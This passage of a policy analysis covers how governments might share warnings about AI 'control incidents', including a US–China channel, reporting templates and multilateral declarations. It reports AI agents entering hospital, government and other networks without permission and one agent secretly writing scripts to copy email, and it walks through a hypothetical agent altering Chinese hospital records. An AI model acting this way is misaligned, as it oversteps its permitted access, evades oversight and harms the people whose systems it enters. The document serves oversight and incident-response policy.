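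Triolo's threshold would have covered the Medicare breach if it had happened in China, and perhaps dozens of smaller contacts, while Chan's would probably have covered none of the known control incidents of 2026. Weekly messages may annoy both governments, but if the channel goes unused for years, it may not work when one of them needs it.

A threshold based on harm also gives the sender a reason to wait until it knows how much harm there is. The 1971 *US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents* avoids this by requiring each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Because the agreement covers "unexplained" incidents, a government cannot wait until it understands what happened.

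The United States and China could combine the two experts' thresholds for AI by listing the places that matter most. An agent that entered a hospital, power grid, water system, bank or government network without permission would trigger a message at once, even if it did no damage. Less important contacts could wait for a regular summary. The list would not reveal either country's secrets, because everyone already knows these places are important.

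Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, since a government that ordered an attack will not report it. It could also help with attacks by criminals or terrorists, whom neither government controls. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the topics Bessent has mentioned for the dialogue include uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to such groups. A warning about a biological weapon would need much stricter limits on who reads it.

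### Who should answer

Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Sisson says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The staff would therefore need to understand an agent's logs and be able to reach a president at any hour.

The channel should run through an existing office that is staffed around the clock, because building a new one takes time. When the United States and Russia set up a cyber channel in 2013, they agreed to send notices about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which had exchanged messages about missiles since 1988. In October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used this channel to warn Russia about interfering in the US election, so it was working even when relations were bad.

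The United States and China have no such shared centre for AI. They could connect their national cybersecurity response teams or use a military line. Their armed forces plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But a military line is wrong for most control incidents, because a message about a civilian incident, such as one at a hospital, looks more threatening when it comes from a general.

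The *US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea* of 1972 set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other and had naval officers from both sides meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Those meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. Officers who had discussed dozens of minor collisions could better judge whether the next one was an accident. AI specialists from the United States and China could prepare in the same way by reviewing minor control incidents together, long before a serious one occurs.

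### What a message should contain, and what the receiver owes

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The actual hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, was a teleprinter, because written text leaves less room for misunderstanding.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* is a good template for the text. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September. It lists what a notifying state must report, as far as it knows: the time and place of the accident, the facility, the "assumed or established cause", the characteristics of the release, and the protective measures it has taken or planned. The state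 then sends updates. The list makes it easier to send an incomplete message, since an official can write "assumed" beside a cause and correct it later. Both the United States and China have joined the convention, so the idea would be familiar to them.

The receiver's duties may be harder to agree on. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry declined and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, but China treated answering as a favour it could withhold to show anger.

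Requiring the duty officer to confirm receipt within, say, an hour would help, because answering would become a routine task instead of a political decision. China could still ignore the rule, but it would be breaking a promise. The rule would also have to apply during disputes over chips, Taiwan or tariffs, when an incident is most dangerous. Triolo expects that a channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

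### How much to expect

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Chan as calling a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thinks Trump is freer to allow talks because he is confident in America's lead. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could make Trump less willing to talk just as the channel became more useful.

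Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Triolo would have both governments first require their own companies to report serious incidents. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in Delo, agree because leading companies in both countries do not reliably supply the information the channel would carry. They suggest that China consider a central task force like the American one.

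Triolo, Lee and Hedlin are right that a channel is not much use without information. New reporting laws could take years, but developers sometimes tell their governments about incidents voluntarily, as Anthropic did with the visa forms. A contact list, a form and a rule about confirming receipt need no legislation. The governments could agree on these in Miami and still have the broader conversation that Bresnick wants.

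### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent on a research task, and the agent, without being told to, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu through a flaw in the hospital's scheduling software. The agent reads some appointment records and changes a few. The developer finds out the next morning, stops the agent and calls a US agency. The rest of this example assumes that the channel exists and that the US government wants to use it.

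The US government needs to know which hospital was broken into, when it happened, what the agent changed and whether any copy of the agent is still running. All of this information comes from the developer, and no federal law clearly requires the developer to report it. A less watchful developer might not notice the intrusion for weeks, and the hospital could easily discover it first.

Washington also has to find out whether any American agency was involved. If a Treasury official tells Beijing that nobody sent the agent, and it turns out that a spy agency did, China will have little reason to believe the next message. Intelligence agencies do not normally tell the Treasury about their operations, so they would need a fast way to check the draft message and object to it without explaining why. But a message that omitted the usual assurance could reveal that the intrusion was deliberate.

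*What Washington can say.* The table adapts the nuclear convention's list to this case.

| Item | First message | What Washington holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | The hospital's name, the server's address and the time of entry in Beijing time | Nothing |
| Event | An AI agent entered without instructions during a test | The developer's training methods and internal tools |
| Current state | The developer has stopped the agent; search for remaining copies continues | How the developer monitors its agents |
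| Effects | The agent read and changed appointment records | Patients' details, which the hospital already has |
| Protective steps | Restore the records from a backup, use the enclosed traces to look for the agent elsewhere, and isolate the scheduling server if this is safe | The flaw, until the software's maker has a fix |
| Cause | Unknown | Engineers' guesses |
| Contact | A technical specialist who can answer questions at any hour | Nothing |

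The flaw is the hardest item to share. China could exploit it against American hospitals that run the same software, so Washington has good reason to keep it secret for a few days. But the Chengdu hospital may not be able to switch off its scheduling system without delaying operations. In that case, Washington could send a temporary rule that blocks the route the agent took, though a skilled reader might work out the flaw from the rule. If patients were in danger and nothing else would protect them, the United States should accept that risk and warn its own hospitals at the same time.

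The message also has to get from Beijing to the hospital in Chengdu. If it goes to the trade officials who negotiated the channel, they have to find the right health or cybersecurity agency, which then has to reach someone at the hospital. OpenAI's warning to Australia stalled in an inbox even though it had only one agency to reach. The two governments should therefore test the route with an invented incident before they need it.

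A denial alone would do little to prove to Beijing that an incident was not an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but that it was unclear how either country would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way, according to The Straits Times.

An early warning gives Beijing better evidence than the denial does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials would normally think there was an 80% chance that such an intrusion was deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would warn them before the hospital noticed in 50% of accidents, but in only 2% of spying operations, since a warning ends the operation. After an early warning, the officials should lower their estimate to about 14%.

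| What happens before the hospital finds the agent | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|
| Washington sends a warning | 14% |
| Washington sends nothing | 89% |

As the second row shows, having a channel makes silence look more suspicious, even when the US government is silent only because the developer has not noticed anything. Better reporting by American developers would therefore also protect the United States from false suspicion.

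The details of the warning can also make it more believable. The enclosed traces let Chinese investigators search other networks for the same intruder, and a spy service with several operations under way would not want to expose them this way. The hospital also has its own records of what happened on its servers. If Washington sends a fingerprint of the agent's log on the first day and shows Beijing the relevant part later, investigators can compare that part with the hospital's records. A match would support the American account, though it would not show who gave the agent its task.

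Some officials in Beijing would still be suspicious, as American officials were about China's balloon in 2023. China expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course, while the United States called it a spy balloon. China gave its explanation only after the Pentagon had made the balloon public, too late to serve as an early warning. If China had reported a stray balloon before it reached North America, Washington might still have doubted the explanation, but it would have had less reason to.

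Sharing information would be much harder if a patient had died. Chinese police would open an investigation, the public would demand a culprit, and the developer's lawyers would advise it to say as little as possible. Washington should still send a first message, because the hospital would need to know at once which records it could no longer trust. The two governments could prepare for this by agreeing that a first message is not an admission of liability.

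### If the agent were Chinese

The channel also has to work in the other direction. If a Chinese company's agent entered a hospital in Ohio, China's reporting rules would not clearly require the company to tell Beijing. Chinese officials might also struggle to interpret a report if they got one. Lee and Hedlin write that many of China's best specialists work at private research institutes, which have no power to demand a company's internal logs.

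Models that anyone can download create a further problem. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and they then know much less about how people use or change them. Suppose a company in Brazil runs a Chinese model on its own computers and the agent strays into the Ohio hospital's systems. As Bessent describes the channel, each side warns about incidents involving its own models, so China would be responsible for this one. But Beijing would have no logs and might never hear about the incident. The Brazilian company would have the logs, but Brazil is not part of the channel.

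## What are other governments setting up together?

Brazil and most other countries are not part of the channel between the United States and China. Governments have started or proposed at least six wider arrangements. Two include the United States, and none includes China. Only the EU's rules require one government to tell another about an incident. As of 4 December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a government had used any of the six to report an AI incident to another government.

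| Arrangement | Members | What they share | Binding? | Reports sent between governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing yet; it asks for shared reporting of serious incidents | No | None, because it has no channel |
| Singapore's proposed pilot | None yet | Failures and near misses that users of AI encounter | No | None |
| Paris declaration | Nine countries, plus companies | Warnings of serious incidents; test results that are not sensitive | No | None made public |
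| Network of AI security institutes | Ten at its launch in 2024, including the EU | Methods and results of model tests | No | None made public |
| EU rules | 27 countries | Serious AI incidents and significant cyber incidents | Yes | None made public |
| Five Eyes partners | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US | Joint advice on AI agents; intelligence | No | None made public |

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

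On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint call for tighter control of the most advanced AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The list remained open to others.

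The call asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

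The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories, according to The Jakarta Post. The American absence matters most for incident reports, since nearly all the agents known to have strayed in 2026 ran on American companies' models. Australia's signature also matters, because three days later its prime minister announced the Medicare breach.

Finland and Norway hosted a follow-up online meeting of leaders on 28 October. Afterwards they announced that experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety and security, but gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

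### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most specific proposal at the October meeting. He suggested a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures across borders, including near misses. He argued that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, who may not see what goes wrong when others use them. Participants would agree on categories and on the details to record, look for a secure way to exchange reports, and try this out before deciding whether a broader arrangement could work. The hosts did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the proposal.

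Users see some failures that developers miss. A ministry that runs an AI agent would probably notice if the agent deleted the wrong files or emailed a stranger, even if nobody at the developer looked at that session. Few such failures would be serious enough for a reporting law to cover. But the pilot would help organisations much less when an agent enters their systems without permission. Services Australia was not using the agent that got into its portal, and did not notice the intrusion.

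A second list of incidents would also help governments estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 60 incidents in a year, users report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the users' 40 incidents, or 30%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 60 / 0.3 = 200 in total. The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 went unreported.

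Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but they probably would not be, because developers and users are both more likely to notice a dramatic failure. This would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so 200 would be closer to a minimum. The method also works only if people can tell when two reports describe the same incident, which is a good reason to agree on the details first, as Wong suggests.

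The quality of reports may be a problem, because a user often can't tell whether an agent broke its limits, hit an ordinary software bug or followed a badly worded instruction. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot who filed a report to clear this up, and a trial program for AI would need staff to do the same. Without them, participants could exchange thousands of complaints that nobody has time to sort.

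### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part. But the United States did not sign the resulting declaration, nor did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

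The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that the list is being updated. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Canadian copy omits "verification" from a list of urgent priorities, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it, so officials may still have been editing the text shortly before publication.

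The declaration covers more of the reporting problem than any other text signed by several governments in 2026. It calls for "rapid alert systems" that build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. It favours timely sharing of information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other warning signs of serious harm, which should include many near misses. This covers sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between companies. No binding rule clearly covered OpenAI's alarms of 27 June and 5 July, but they would arguably have counted as warning signs under the declaration.

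The wording is weaker than this list suggests. Signatories say they are "committed" to sharing information in general, but they only "recognize the value" of aligning their categories, exchanging timely reports and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline, names no contact office and does not define a control incident, although the American agencies had published a definition three weeks earlier.

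The firmest promise in this part of the declaration is that governments will offer secure, confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These whistleblowing channels make hidden incidents more likely to come out. For example, an engineer in a developer's London office could tell the British government about an incident the developer had kept quiet, but the declaration does not say whether Britain would then tell Canada.

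OpenAI and Anthropic's signatures partly make up for their government's absence. Of the eight incidents or groups of incidents from 2026 with known dates or discoverers, two involved OpenAI's agents, four involved Anthropic's, and one happened in tests at Britain's AISI. Only the Gemini break-ins involved a developer that hasn't signed the declaration. That count may overstate the signatories' coverage, since a company willing to sign may also be more willing to disclose, and nobody knows what the others have kept private. Australia is on neither list of signatories, despite the Medicare breach.

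Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who does not object to the declaration but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. "It hasn't worked before," he said of voluntary standards. He is right that nothing in the declaration would have forced OpenAI to write to Australia sooner. Still, a company that has publicly promised early warnings is easier to embarrass when it waits a month. An early test came on 18 November, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy email secretly. It is not publicly known whether the company warned any of the signatory governments first.

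### Testing institutes and intelligence partners

The Paris signatories want to do their work on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as its first members. The members develop ways to test models and compare their results, and several of them tested AI agents together in 2025. The declaration gives the network a role in making tests comparable across countries but does not mention it in the part about incidents.

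Pairs of institutes also work together. Soon after the first institutes opened, Canada and Britain agreed to collaborate more closely, according to ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway announced that AISI and AI Norway would exchange knowledge of "the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems". The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* lists this among several areas that ministers will explore. The exchange could cover capability findings, but the statement does not mention incidents.

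The institutes' staff are well suited to read incident reports because they test agents and can interpret their logs. But companies and victims do not usually report to them. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach late and almost by chance. The institutes would first need their own cybersecurity agencies to include them before they could pass warnings to each other. They would also need steady access to models, which AISI briefly seemed likely to lose in September.

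The Five Eyes intelligence partners have instead published advice. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, their cybersecurity agencies jointly urged organisations to adopt AI agents carefully and not to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also warned that agents can gradually gain more permissions than they need and that records of their actions can be unclear. Organisations can use this advice without knowing which incidents, if any, prompted it, so publishing it carries almost no risk of a leak. But a ministry can't learn from it that an agent is in its network today.

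A secret warning about an AI agent would probably travel fastest between these five countries, because they have exchanged intelligence for decades and already have rules for protecting it. But what they can share depends on what the US government knows. TechTarget reports that when the White House's cyber office asked technology companies about AI and cybersecurity, some hesitated to hand over sensitive information. If a developer does not tell the US government about an incident, the other four have to find out from the developer, the victim or their own intelligence agencies.

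### Binding rules inside the EU

The EU's strongest rules for passing warnings between governments come from cybersecurity law. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations such as hospitals, energy suppliers and cloud companies to send their national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the authority must inform the other affected states without undue delay.

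The directive also lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, and every three months each country sends anonymised totals to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These rules apply whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, so nobody has to work out which before sending a warning. But they rely mainly on victims to report, and most victims noticed nothing in 2026. A report filed as an ordinary break-in may also never reach anyone who studies AI.

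The AI Act adds a second route. Once its rules on high-risk systems apply, a national authority that learns of a serious incident will have to notify the European Commission immediately. The Act is less explicit about when the AI Office must pass on the reports it receives from developers of general-purpose models. It is unclear, for example, whether national governments received OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

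### The case for an international body

Støre has compared the institution he and Stubb propose to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In the open letter published on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries propose a body to set containment standards for advanced AI systems with cyber capabilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. CNA reports that the signatories want the registry to become public eventually. They also want developers to keep new models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and to adopt strict containment standards immediately while governments negotiate.

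A registry would be most useful for spotting a cause that several incidents share. Its staff could have linked the break-ins that began in Irregular's test environment as soon as the second report arrived, then asked who else used that supplier. A registry would also help countries such as Sierra Leone or Moldova, which have few other ways to get a warning because they have no frontier developers and are not in the Five Eyes or the EU.

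Eventually making the registry public is reasonable for the cyber incidents the letter covers, but a registry that also covered biology might have to keep some details secret permanently.

The scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, and the 2026 record gives them some support. Developers disclosed most of the known incidents without a clear legal duty to do so, but they often chose to wait, and victims in other countries need the timing not to be left to developers. A registry would not solve this by itself. If states joined but let their companies decide what to report, the registry would contain the same incidents that companies already disclose.

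### The case against

Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Her view has some merit, because the Act already applies to American developers that sell in Europe, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A new international body would be unlikely to get such powers, and negotiating one could take officials away from enforcing the Act.

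But the Act does more to regulate companies than to help governments share information about incidents. Its definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses and may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Its duties also apply only if a model is on the EU market, so they might not apply to an incident with a model that a developer tests but never sells in Europe. Most importantly, the Act was written to protect Europeans. It lets the Commission share information with foreign regulators but does not require it to warn countries such as Australia or Kenya.

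The Commission's position is less settled than Virkkunen's remark suggests. Less than three weeks earlier, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which included exploring an international institution. The two positions are compatible if the Act is enough for Europe and the institution is for everyone else. The list of participants at the Paris meeting included no official EU representatives, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Their absence makes it harder to connect the declaration to the only existing binding system.

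The US government's objection goes further. President Trump promised in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post reports, and his administration relies on the voluntary White House accord. Voluntary measures can start without a treaty, and companies may be more candid with an office that can't punish them, as pilots are when reporting to NASA. However, the accord doesn't require incident reporting, so it is more an alternative to the scientists' containment standards than to their registry.

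A body without the United States and China would lack power over most of the companies that could supply reports to its registry. It could not require OpenAI to keep its logs, nor could it check whether a Chinese developer had left something out of a report. It could still collect reports from victims and from developers that choose to cooperate, and it could set a common format that American companies might find convenient. China also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, so a Western-led body could face a competitor. Even if the United States joined, it might later withdraw, as it did from the World Health Organization in January 2026.

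### A few willing states or all of them?

The table compares three possible groups: the nine countries on the Dutch list of Paris signatories, the 24 that have signed either the Paris declaration or the September call, and all 193 UN members. It uses two invented probabilities: each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a sensitive report, and each member has a 6% chance of discovering an incident another has hidden.

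| Countries in the group | Agreements needed if every pair negotiates its own | Chance that a recipient leaks a report | Chance that someone discovers a hidden incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 8% | 39% |
| 24 | 276 | 21% | 76% |
| 193 | 18,528 | 85% | Almost 100% |

A small group has the advantage in *speed*. Countries need rules for protecting secret information before they can exchange it freely, and they often negotiate these in pairs. Canada and France, for example, announced a General Security of Information Agreement in June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). A universal body could replace thousands of such agreements with one for each member, but governments would have to create it first. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957, even though both the United States and the Soviet Union took part.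 Developers would release several generations of AI models during a similar delay.

*Trust* is less clear-cut. A small group can choose its members and is less likely to leak, so it suits early warnings that name unpatched software. But a larger group has more members who might notice a hidden incident, which gives each government a stronger reason to report. The table probably overstates this advantage for the universal body, because many small states could discover very little. Members would also have to tell each other what they found, and each might prefer to let another member confront a powerful country.

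The universal body has the advantage on *coverage* if the right countries join. The nine Paris signatories include AISI's home country but neither of the two countries with the most important developers. Combining them with the September signatories would add Australia, Germany and Singapore, but still neither of those two countries. A weakness in widely used software can also affect any country, so if a warning goes to only 24 governments, the other 169 UN members have to wait for the public advice.

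Governments could begin by sharing early warnings within a small group, since warnings require a few trusted people who answer at any hour. They could also publish lesson reports for every country, at almost no risk if the reports leave out sensitive detail. Governments could do both without waiting for a universal body to agree on them.

Small groups can also grow. In 1997 the G8, a group of eight large economies, set up a network of police contacts available around the clock to preserve electronic evidence, and dozens of other countries later joined. Each new member gained a practical benefit and had to provide little more than a contact who would answer. A group for AI warnings could expand in the same way, though the United States was in the police network from the start.

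Britain may try to bring in the missing countries through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and India. It holds the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the centre of the discussions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a plan it disliked.
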